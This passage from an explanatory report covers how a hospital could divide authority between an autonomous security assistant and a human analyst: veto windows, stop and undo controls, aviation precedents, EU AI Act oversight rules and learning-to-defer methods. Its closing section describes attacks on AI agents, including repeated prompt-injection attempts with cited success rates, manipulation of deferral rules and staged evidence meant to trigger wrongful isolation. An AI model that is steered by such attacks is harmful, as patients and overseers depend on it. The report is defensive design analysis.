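| 30 seconds | Notices the announcement and starts reading | Connected |
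| 60 seconds | Is halfway through the message | The assistant isolates it |
| 90 seconds | Finishes reading | Offline for 30 seconds |
| 120 seconds | Decides to cancel | Offline for 60 seconds |

She can use the veto only by cancelling before she has read the reason, though the hospital could still describe this arrangement as human control. The window is worse than letting the assistant act at once, because it prevents no mistakes. In a real attack it also gives the intruder another minute, enough to do 1.5 points of damage at the rate used in the threshold calculation.

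A 120-second window would also be too short if those times are averages, because she would often take longer. The hospital should time her in unannounced drills, at night and with other alerts open, and base the window on her slower responses. Suppose she finishes within four minutes nine times out of ten. With the costs and error rates from the earlier calculation, a four-minute window has a lower expected loss than acting at once when the probability of a real attack is below about 0.36. Above that, the delay and the risk of a mistaken veto do more harm than her corrections prevent.

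A person needs far more time to review several announcements at once. If the assistant announces ten actions together, and she takes 90 seconds to read and decide on each, she needs at least 15 minutes to get through them all. Ten separate four-minute countdowns would run out long before she finished.

A "hold" button helps with a single announcement. If the analyst presses it as soon as she notices the message, and it adds two minutes to the original 60 seconds, she can finish with a minute to spare. If she doesn't respond, the assistant still acts on time. The hospital would need to limit the number of holds, because if an analyst could hold every action indefinitely, the assistant would again need approval before acting. More time also doesn't guarantee better checking, as the weak error detection in the drone experiment suggests.

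### Stopping an action partway

A stop button is useful only for actions that take a while. The assistant can isolate a server before the analyst has time to press the button, but resetting the passwords of 400 accounts or restoring a ward's files takes long enough for her to step in.

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off has a value of zero. On a real network, stopping an action halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting. If the assistant is moving a hospital ward's records to a clean server and the analyst stops it partway, nurses may find some patients' records on one server and some on the other. The designer therefore has to choose safe stopping points in advance. In this case, the assistant might finish moving the current patient's file, leave the old server readable and report which records it has moved.

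Halting the assistant doesn't necessarily stop the automatic responses to an attack. The assistant may already have sent commands to hundreds of machines, or a separate playbook may respond to the same alert and isolate the server again. The analyst needs a single control that suspends every automatic response affecting the server and works even if the assistant has crashed. The hospital must also protect that control, because an intruder who impersonates the analyst could use it to switch off the defence.

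People sometimes struggle against automation without switching it off. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, in Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A team at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, considered this and other accidents in a 1996 report on cockpit automation.

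Similarly, the hospital's analyst could reconnect the file server by hand, only for the assistant to detect the same traffic and isolate the server again. This could happen several times, with the ward's records appearing and disappearing. Reconnecting the server by hand should therefore also suspend the assistant's permission to isolate it, and the analyst's screen should confirm the suspension.

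### Undoing an action afterwards

When the assistant acts first and people correct it later, a mistake harms the ward until somebody discovers it. The first person to notice is often a nurse who can't open a patient's record, and she may take it for an ordinary network fault. If the help desk assumes the same, the server can stay isolated until morning. A message on the nurse's screen saying that a security system has disconnected the server, with a number to call, would shorten the outage more than another alert in the security operations centre.

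The analyst then has to decide whether reconnecting the server is safe. If the isolation was correct, reversing it lets the intruder continue. She has much the same incomplete evidence that the assistant had, and the ward is pressing her for an answer. She may be able to let the ward's own computers reach the server while keeping the rest of the network blocked.

One wrong diagnosis can also lead to several actions. The assistant might isolate the server, disable the backup account and block the contractor's address. Reconnecting the server restores the ward's access to its records but leaves the other two changes in place. The next night's backup fails, and nobody connects the failure with the false alarm. Whoever reverses the mistake needs a list of everything the assistant did because of that diagnosis, and a way to undo all of it together.

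### What makes containment reversible

Reversal depends on saved state, a record of how things were before the assistant changed them. For the file server, this would include its network rules, the status of its accounts and the programs that were running. The hospital should keep the record where neither the assistant nor an intruder can alter it. Undoing only the assistant's own changes is safer than restoring everything to the saved state. If a technician changed a network rule at 02:30 to keep the pharmacy working, restoring the rules of 02:10 would cut the pharmacy off.

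Automatic expiry, such as the 30-minute limit on blocking new connections, reduces the harm of a mistake nobody notices. The timer should run on the equipment that enforces the block, because a timer inside the assistant stops if the assistant crashes. A patient intruder can wait for the block to expire. But if the assistant can renew the block by itself without limit, the time limit has no effect, so the hospital might allow it one renewal and require a person for the next. Expiry suits small blocks better than isolating a server that is probably infected.

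Restoration also needs testing. Reconnecting the network may take seconds, but the records program might then spend 40 minutes checking its database, and the hospital would discover that delay only by trying. Isolation that cuts every connection also blocks the command to reconnect, much as many machines in the CrowdStrike outage could not download the fix. Endpoint tools usually avoid this by keeping a channel open to their own console, and that channel needs testing too.

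The faster staff can reverse a wrong isolation, the more the assistant should do alone. In the threshold calculation, a wrong isolation caused 20 points of harm. Suppose this came from ten patients who each lost two hours, mostly because nobody had noticed the mistake. If a nurse instead reports it after ten minutes and a technician restores the server in five, the harm falls to 2.5 points. With a 20-minute approval delay and the other numbers unchanged, the probability of a real attack above which the assistant should act alone drops from 0.25 to 0.04. Even the ordinary alarm, with a probability of 0.09, would then justify immediate isolation.

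That result is too optimistic because it treats every minute of the outage as equally harmful. Suppose one wrong isolation in 200 causes a serious medication error, counted as 4,000 points of harm, however quickly the technician works. The average harm from a wrong isolation then rises by 20 points to 22.5, and the threshold returns to about 0.27. These figures are all invented, but they show how a small chance of permanent harm can cancel most of the benefit of quick restoration.

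An outage can also cause harm after the server is back. Nurses record doses on paper during the outage. When the electronic records reopen, they look normal but lack those doses until somebody enters them, so a doctor who trusts them could prescribe a drug twice. A read-only copy of the medication charts, kept on the ward and refreshed every few minutes, would reduce harm during the outage. Afterwards, the ward needs a clear warning that its records are incomplete.

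### Überlingen and the order to climb

Aviation has had to decide who has the final say when only seconds are left. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems give the crews coordinated instructions, called resolution advisories, but the crews still fly the manoeuvre. Usually one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

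On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) describes how TCAS, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed its crew to climb at almost the same time as the Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend quickly. One crew member pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order after 14 seconds, and they obeyed it. The Boeing's crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the second order. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died.

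The Tupolev's crew compared TCAS's instruction with the human controller's and trusted the controller, which is often what people hope a supervisor will do. But the controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, and the Boeing was already descending on TCAS's instruction. The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

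The rules gave the crew little help. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account by a company that sells flights in military jets, notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, also criticised ambiguity in the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted those rules differently. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, was the most widely criticised party in the investigation, so it would be unfair to blame the accident only on one crew's choice.

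The BFU's *Investigation Report* (2004) concluded that crews should follow a resolution advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left, and the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. ICAO had already changed its rules. According to MiGFlug, a resolution advisory has taken precedence over a controller's instruction since November 2003. Japanese investigators had asked for the same change after a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001.

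An override can be dangerous when it changes only one part of a coordinated response. At the hospital, a technician might connect the only clean backup because the file server is isolated, while the analyst, unaware of the backup, reconnects the server. Each needs to see the other's actions, and the hospital needs to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority.

The analyst should not always obey the assistant. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, works with cooperating aircraft on a narrow problem and gives only a few kinds of instruction. The assistant, by contrast, faces an intruder who may be trying to make it isolate the wrong machine. If the analyst were forbidden to overrule the assistant, that rule would then help the intruder.

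### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The U.S. Air Force's design criteria require the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and then to manoeuvre the aircraft automatically. The two criteria conflict, because earlier activation would leave more room for error but would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. The system therefore waits until the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, and the pilot can still override it.

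If the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had to wait for a pilot's approval, it couldn't save pilots who are unable to respond. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness from the force of a manoeuvre before the system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither page has a date, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and it claims the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. The count of saves doesn't confirm that percentage, because it leaves out unnecessary pull-ups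 and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The technology reached the newer F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians still maintaining it for F-16s in March 2026.

Auto GCAS is probably the best aviation precedent for letting a machine act first, but it has unusual advantages. The position of the ground is known, the manoeuvre is short, and a needless pull-up usually does little harm at a safe height. The hospital doesn't know when an intruder will reach the backups, so its assistant has no equally clear last moment at which to act. The closest equivalent might be the moment someone tries to delete them. The assistant could block the deletion for ten minutes and call the analyst, who could lift the block if the deletion was legitimate. This would be a much smaller step than isolating the server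 on the first suspicion, and would leave the ward's records available.

### Eighteen aviation incidents

A wider set of cases suggests that overrides often fail before the pilot reaches the controls. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They traced what the automation did in each case and how its behaviour, the crew's understanding and the real situation diverged.

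Automated systems could constrain, counteract or overrule the crew's attempts to recover, as at Nagoya. Crews could also be unsure who or what had authority over a function, partly because the automation changed its configuration without making the change clear. When crews had trouble changing the configuration, control could return to them late and suddenly. In some cases one automated system compensated for another's fault, which let the aircraft reach a state that was even harder to recover from.

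An assistant in a hospital's security operations centre could easily hand over to a human too late. Suppose it responds to failing logins by restarting a service and blocking more and more addresses. The analyst's screen shows no sign of trouble until 02:40, when the assistant reaches the limit of its permissions and hands her the case. By then half the hospital is offline, and she has to work out which failures came from an attack and which from the blocks. An earlier handover, with a record of each change, would have left her with a smaller problem.

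Woods does not give the number of cases behind each finding, and incidents are a biased sample because investigators rarely examine flights on which the automation worked smoothly. The findings therefore show how control can fail but provide little evidence of how often it does. They also include evidence for keeping people involved, because flight crews were central to resolving the automation's misbehaviour, mainly by changing which systems were active.

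To do that, people need to know what the automation will do next. Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams that show the coming actions of several software agents alongside other events. At the hospital, such a diagram could show that the assistant will propose isolation if two more machines start behaving oddly. The analyst could then start checking before a veto window opened, which would shorten the 30 seconds she needs to notice the announcement and perhaps the reading time. However, Woods describes the existing diagrams as custom examples, and the tools to produce them at scale do not yet exist.

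### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these abilities in AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, level of autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

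These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article leaves much to judgement. It does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also sets no minimum length for a veto window, but a provider would find it hard to argue that a 60-second window enables an override if the operator needs 120 seconds to decide. The reference to a safe state rules out a stop button that leaves the ward's records split between two servers.

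Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

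Tools used only for cybersecurity mostly fall outside the Act's critical-infrastructure category, which covers safety components. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". The European Commission gives security monitoring for energy-grid networks as an example. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, reaches the same conclusion but warns that a system may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

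The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains the two conditions of the product route. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must require assessment by an outside body. A component can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker intended it for something else. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a document in which the Commission expected AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. The report is undated and may not reflect the 2026 amendments, so the status of these components is less clear than that of network monitoring.

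The hospital's assistant would therefore probably be outside Article 14 if it only watches the network and contains attacks there. If a manufacturer built a similar assistant into an infusion pump, where a wrong action could stop a patient's medication, the product rules might make it high-risk. Because the cybersecurity exclusion includes the word "solely", a hospital that later let its assistant manage equipment for reasons other than security could no longer assume that the exclusion covered it.

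## Changing who decides during an attack

A level of autonomy that suits the hospital at 21:00, when the analyst is at her desk with one open case, may be wrong at 02:10. In the earlier calculation, the assistant should act alone if the probability of an attack is above 0.25 when approval takes 20 minutes, but above only 0.08 when approval takes two hours. The delay can grow that much in one night, so the hospital may want to shift authority between the analyst and the assistant during an attack.

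Mixed initiative is a design in which either the human or the assistant can start, hand over or take back a task. In practice, it is a set of rules. Horvitz's two thresholds, which separate doing nothing, asking and acting, are rules for starting a task. Other rules cover handing over. When pilots hand over control, one says that the other has it and keeps flying until the other confirms. If the assistant passes the file server case to the analyst, it should likewise remain responsible until she accepts. Otherwise each may assume that the other is dealing with it, much like the flight crews who were unsure who had authority over a function. The assistant should also tell her what it has already done, which blocks are about to expire and what it was going to do next.

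The hospital needs separate rules for taking a task back. When the analyst takes over the file server, the assistant should start no new actions there and should show her any that are half finished. The hospital also has to decide whether the assistant can take a case back from her. If she accepts a case and then leaves to handle a second emergency, the case might return to the assistant after ten minutes without activity, with a warning on her screen first.

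### Who changes the level

Adaptive automation changes its own level of autonomy, while in adaptable automation the human changes it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, define adaptive automation more narrowly, as changing in response to a detected change in the person's state, such as physical signs of a high workload. They also point out that the designer or operator sets the conditions for this in advance. A person therefore has some say in both designs, but in the adaptive one she makes her choices before the attack and may have forgotten the details by the time they matter.

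*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a trade-off between what the human and machine can achieve together, the human's workload and the machine's unpredictability. An adaptive assistant, which sets its own level of autonomy, saves the analyst the work of choosing one and can change it in a second, even while she is asleep. But she may return from another case to find that an assistant that used to ask permission now acts alone. With an adaptable assistant, the analyst sets the level herself, so she always knows what it is. But she has to remember to change it, and she has the least attention to spare for that when she most needs help. If she is asleep, the change waits until she wakes.

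The assistant could instead propose a change and let her confirm it, which avoids the surprise but adds a request to her queue. Or the hospital could let either of them lower the assistant's authority but only a person raise it. This rule is less cautious than it looks, because on a night with 5.5 requests an hour, lowering the assistant's authority would bring back a two-hour wait for every decision.

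Hospitals have less evidence on this choice than they would want. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of empirical studies, describes the research as fragmented, often focusing on isolated phases of teamwork or single problems such as trust and overlooking the need to adapt in real work.

### What should trigger a change

An event that separate software can confirm, such as an attempt to delete the backups, is a safer trigger for giving the assistant more authority than the severity of the attack. With severity as the trigger, the assistant might ask before acting on a strange login but act immediately when something starts encrypting files. But the assistant usually estimates the severity itself, so if it mistakes a backup job for ransomware, it also gives itself more authority to act on the mistake. Even with a confirmed event, the hospital still has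 to rate the response separately.

A workload trigger gives the assistant more authority when the analyst is overloaded. Researchers have tried to detect overload from bodily signals, but a hospital could simply count the requests waiting for her. The limits for raising and lowering the assistant's authority would need to be well apart. If the level rose at five waiting requests and fell at four, it might change every few minutes, and she would lose track of it. The hospital could raise the level at five requests and lower it only after the queue has stayed below two for a quarter of an hour. The extra authority should probably cover only small actions, such as short blocks on new connections. Overload is a good reason to relieve the analyst of routine requests, but a wrong isolation would harm the ward just as much as at any other time.

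Lost contact is harder to interpret. The analyst may be asleep, her phone may be dead, or the intruder may have cut the connection. Sending a test message to her console and phone every minute would reveal a broken connection before the assistant needs it, and the assistant could then try a second person by another route. The hospital also has to plan for her return. If contact comes back while the assistant is disabling accounts, handing her full control at once would leave her with a half-finished action she knows nothing about.

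### When time runs out

Elapsed time is easy to misuse as a trigger, though it seems the simplest one. Suppose the assistant called the analyst at 02:10 and it is now 02:30. The damage of the past 20 minutes is already done, so whether to keep waiting depends on how much longer she will take. In the queue model used earlier, a request that has waited 20 minutes has the same expected wait ahead of it as a new one, so the time already passed is no reason to stop waiting.

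Silence becomes a reason to act when it suggests she isn't going to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that she is unreachable one time in ten and otherwise answers after five minutes on average, with the same kind of variation. After 10 minutes of silence, the chance that she is unreachable rises from 10% to 45%, and after 20 minutes it is 86%.

The hospital can use this to set a deadline. Each extra minute of waiting does 1.5 points of damage if the attack is real, but it also gives her a chance to answer and prevent a mistake. Given the earlier figures for harm and error rates, the assistant should stop waiting after about 26 minutes if the probability of an attack is 0.09, and after about 16 minutes if it is 0.25. At 0.35, it should wait less than a minute. If the damage is likely to jump, for example because the intruder is close to the backups, all these deadlines become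 shorter.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argued that a machine should sometimes take over a decision when people have too little time to make it. His example, in *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions* (2000), is an engine failure warning as an airliner accelerates for take-off. Up to a speed called V1, the crew can still stop on the runway, and beyond it they have to take off. Pilots have time to judge whether an early warning is genuine, but they may not have enough time if it comes just before V1. Inagaki compared the expected results of leaving the decision to the pilot and to the computer, and concluded that neither should have authority throughout the take-off run.

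His conclusion conflicts with a common principle of cockpit design, that the human always has final authority. One argument for the principle is that people shouldn't be held responsible for outcomes they had no power to prevent. This objection is serious if the machine decides for itself when to take over, but weaker if the people responsible have agreed on the conditions beforehand. Airlines do this when they calculate V1 before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The hospital can also calculate its deadlines in advance, though from much poorer data.

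Inagaki and his colleagues also added a level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, between giving the human time to veto an action and acting before telling the human. At this level, the computer announces what it is about to do, to prevent surprise, and then does it without leaving time for a veto. A 60-second veto window is effectively level 6.5 for an analyst who needs 120 seconds, and the hospital would do better to describe it that way.

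### Plays agreed in advance

Miller and Parasuraman proposed that people delegate to automation the way a sports team uses a playbook. The players practise each play beforehand, so during the game the captain can call a complicated manoeuvre with a single word. A supervisor can similarly call a play and let the automation fill in the details, or specify some herself when she has the time and a reason. This reduces the workload that adaptable automation places on her, because she chooses among a few prepared plans instead of adjusting many settings. She is also less likely to be surprised, since the automation stays within a plan she knows.

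IMPACT, a research system from US military laboratories, applies the idea to drones. One operator supervises a team of air, ground and sea vehicles. She might call a play to inspect a point on the map, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. She can accept the proposal, pick a different vehicle or tell the software to prioritize speed over saving fuel.

A play sets a goal and limits and lets the assistant choose the steps within those limits, whereas the playbooks that security teams already run fix the steps in advance. Both depend on someone foreseeing the situation. If no play fits the attack, the assistant has to use its ordinary permissions.

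### A play for the file server

*The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security leaders, recommends keeping one table of what AI agents may do. Each row names a workflow, how much autonomy the agent has for each kind of action, and the person who answers for the agent's actions. It also records where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, which events trigger a review of the decision, and when the row expires. The play below, for the invented hospital, uses most of these entries, and its numbers are illustrative.

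| Part of the play | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Accountable person | The head of IT security, with the ward's senior nurse agreeing the limits on lost records |
| Trigger | Between 20:00 and 07:00, the file server contacts more than 200 machines in five minutes |
| Permitted at once | Copy the server's logs and memory; check the program, the account and the backup calendar; block connections to new machines; call the analyst and the ward |
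| Permitted if the probability of an attack is above 0.4 | Isolate the server and tell the analyst |
| Permitted if it is between 0.25 and 0.4 | Isolate the server after 20 minutes without an answer |
| Condition for any isolation | Intensive care is not using the server, and the ward has confirmed that it has a usable copy of its medication charts |
| Not permitted | Wiping the server, restoring a backup or isolating any other server |
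| Expiry | The block ends after 30 minutes and the assistant can renew it once. Permission to isolate ends when the analyst takes the case, or two hours after the trigger |
| Review | After every use, after any change in which wards use the server, and every three months |

The 20-minute wait is longer than the 16 minutes calculated above for a probability of 0.25 because the block is already limiting the damage. If the block reduces the damage from 1.5 points a minute to 0.5, the deadline becomes about 23 minutes at a probability of 0.25 and 15 minutes at 0.35, so 20 is a reasonable single figure. At 0.09, the same calculation would favour isolation after about half an hour. The play doesn't allow isolation at that probability, because a hospital may not trust so low an estimate enough to cut off a ward's access to its records.

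When the assistant's permission to isolate expires, the server it has already isolated stays offline until a person decides whether to reconnect it. The assistant keeps calling until it reaches somebody.

The analyst's report should fit on her phone. It might read: "File server isolated at 02:30 after 20 minutes without an answer. From 02:10 it contacted 340 machines, using a program we run on other servers but have not seen on this one. Estimated probability of an attack: 0.30. Evidence against: the same contractor changed two other backup jobs this week. The ward confirmed at 02:14 that it has printed charts. New connections are also blocked until 02:40. One button reverses both actions." The report includes evidence against an attack so that she can check the conclusion.

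The hospital also has to enforce the play. Sasha Slankamenac of Dariel, a consultancy, told IT-Online that an agent will probably follow an instruction in its prompt, but that it shouldn't have permission to do anything important unless the workflow includes an approval step. Here, ordinary software would release the isolation command only once the play's conditions are met. Slankamenac also wants an organisation's leaders to name the processes in which an agent can act immediately, accepting that perhaps one or two percent of its actions will be false positives that somebody has to reverse. That error rate may be realistic for phishing emails but probably isn't for important servers, as in the hypothetical year when two of three isolations were wrong.

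### Learning which cases to hand over

The play's thresholds come from people. Machine-learning researchers have also developed a method, called learning to defer, that trains a model together with a rule that sends each case either to the model or to a human. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced it in *Predict Responsibly*. In a simple form, training minimises the average over all cases of

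(1 − r(x))·ℓ_M(x) + r(x)·(ℓ_H(x) + c)

Here x is a case, such as an alert with its logs. The rule r(x) is 0 if the model decides and 1 if the human does. ℓ_M and ℓ_H are the losses from the model's and the human's decisions, and c is the added loss from asking the human. Older methods applied a fixed penalty whenever a model declined to decide, so the choice depended only on the model's confidence. In learning to defer, the choice also depends on how well the human does on that kind of case. If c is zero and every error is equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model. An analyst might therefore receive a case on which the model's confidence is 95%, because she is right 99% of the time on such cases, while the model might keep a case at 75% confidence because she would do worse on it.

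A hypothetical year with 1,000 alerts illustrates the potential gain from changing who decides. Of these alerts, 800 are for routine malware and 200 are for odd server traffic.

| Who decides | Errors on routine malware | Errors on odd server traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| The analyst decides everything | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| The model takes the malware and the analyst the odd traffic | 24 | 20 | 44 |
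| The same division, after joint training | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The model and the analyst are equally accurate overall, but dividing the alerts between them nearly halves the errors. Joint training can reduce errors further because the model no longer needs to be good at odd server traffic and can specialise in malware.

The deferral rule is hard to train because it switches abruptly between the model and the human, while the usual training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a smooth substitute loss and proved that minimising it leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

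The method assumes that the human will keep making errors at the same rate as in the training data. At the hospital, the rule could change that rate. The analyst now sees only odd server traffic, some of it at 02:10, and no longer handles the routine alerts that taught her what is normal. If her accuracy on odd traffic falls from 90% to 60%, she makes 80 errors instead of 20. The total rises to 96, more than if either the analyst or the model handled every case. The rule will keep sending her these cases until somebody retrains it, and the specialised model may no longer be good enough to handle them.

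Training also requires many cases where the hospital knows both what the analyst decided and what was actually happening. The hospital could collect these for phishing emails within months, but it might have only a few for server isolations. The simple objective also treats c as constant, although asking does much more harm when an intruder is close to the backups. For rare, serious actions, the written play is the better choice for now.

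An attacker can also interfere with the rule that assigns each case to a decision-maker. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which only this rule is trained and the models and human experts are fixed. It shows that small changes to an input can send a case to the wrong decision-maker, or to one the attacker has chosen. It also presents a training method that resists such changes, with mathematical guarantees. Guarantees of this kind cover changes only up to a limited size, and an intruder on a hospital's network can alter much more than a few details of the traffic.

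### What people say they want from an adaptive teammate

A hospital might also ask incident responders when they would want an assistant to change its level of autonomy. Hauptman and colleagues did so in *Adapt and Overcome*. They surveyed 103 participants using ten short descriptions of incident-response situations that focused on the AI teammate's autonomy. They then interviewed 22 of the participants about how an adaptive agent would affect their team's performance and cohesion.

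The study concludes that a team can assign levels of autonomy by work cycle, based on how formal the procedures and how predictable the tasks are at each stage. Incident response moves from preparation through detection and containment to recovery, and everyone on the team usually knows which stage they are in. A change of level between stages should therefore surprise the analyst less than one triggered by a hidden workload score. On the most natural reading, the assistant would have more freedom where the work is formal and predictable. At the hospital, it could check the backup calendar on its own, but a person would judge whether the ward can manage without its records.

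The survey and interviews measured preferences, not performance. Participants did not defend a network, and reading a vignette involves none of the pressure of an attack at 02:10. People may also feel comfortable with an arrangement under which they catch few of the machine's mistakes, as in the drone experiment. The study's claim that human-like ways of adapting are vital to effective teams also goes beyond what opinions about hypothetical teammates can establish. Still, preferences matter to the hospital, because an analyst who dislikes how her assistant changes level may switch it off.

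### The US Army's continuum of acceptable risk

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on cyber defence. They came from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond.

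The exercise was closer to a seminar, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and officers asked questions, but the exercise didn't test any level of autonomy. Its main result was a policy question from Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army, who asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents. He also told reporters that it wasn't enough for AI to augment the human, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*.

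Such a continuum would be a severity trigger for a whole organisation, and it isn't obvious whether greater severity should give agents more autonomy or less. In wartime, an alarm is more likely to be real and each minute of delay may do more damage, so there is more reason to let agents act alone. But wrongly isolating a system also does more harm when troops depend on the network, which raises the threshold for acting alone, as it did when intensive care used the hospital's server. The Army might therefore want agents to have more autonomy in wartime to block suspicious traffic, but less to disconnect a command post.

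In August the Army asked companies to propose an agentic system called IRON for a pilot named Project Griffin. IRON is to respond automatically, for example by isolating a machine, when network activity meets specified thresholds. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reports that administrators must be able to adjust the confidence thresholds for different levels of response, stop pending high-level actions within seconds and undo commands. People would therefore set the conditions, as in adaptable automation, and the system would act once those conditions were met. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh said that the agents would respond with a human operator and "perhaps in the future even autonomously".

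*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Army chose AWS, which had taken part in the exercise, and World Wide Technology for the pilot. The Army received more than 100 submissions, and the two awards total $2.6 million.

Army Cyber Command has also been building its own agents. In August, Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that humans remained responsible for all risk and that no agent had been allowed to assume any. By October, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026), the command had a governance board to decide whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised after people have watched it work, but Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI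 Agents on Its Networks* (2026) adds that the command retrains agents when necessary and gradually expands their autonomy as they show what they can do.

These public accounts describe granting authority task by task, over weeks or months. They don't include a finished continuum or specify who would raise the agents' authority in a crisis, how quickly, or what would lower it again. Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army's own Cyber Institute are less comfortable with the pace. They argue that AI is changing cyber operations faster than the means of using it responsibly are developing, and they call the resulting gaps a "control deficit".

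The board's decisions will depend on how well people can check what the agents do. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, and that each team of agents checks in with its human team every day. If both statements hold for the same work, each daily check has to cover about three months of an officer's output.

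## When the attacker exploits the assistant or the operator

The Army's governance board can judge an agent only on cases the agent has already handled, and an intruder can choose different ones. Every error rate used so far has this weakness. If the hospital's assistant wrongly isolated a server in one of every thousand harmless cases last year, those cases were events like rescheduled backups and faulty scripts, which nobody designed to cause a mistake. An intruder who finds a case that triggers the error can repeat it every night, and the assistant's error rate on that intruder's activity will be close to 100%.

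Repeated attempts also help an attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, in which a testing tool tried to make it follow instructions hidden in material it read while coding. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would have been about 99%, so the model evidently resisted some attacks much better than others. Still, a hospital that considered only the 4.7% rate for a single attempt would badly underestimate its risk.

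An attacker can target the assistant, the analyst or the messages between them, so shifting authority between the assistant and the analyst may only change which of them the attacker targets.

### Staging false signs

An intruder can get the assistant to shut down a healthy server by making the server look infected. If a hospital ward's records are on that server, the ward loses access to them just as it would in a ransomware attack, even though the intruder used no ransomware.

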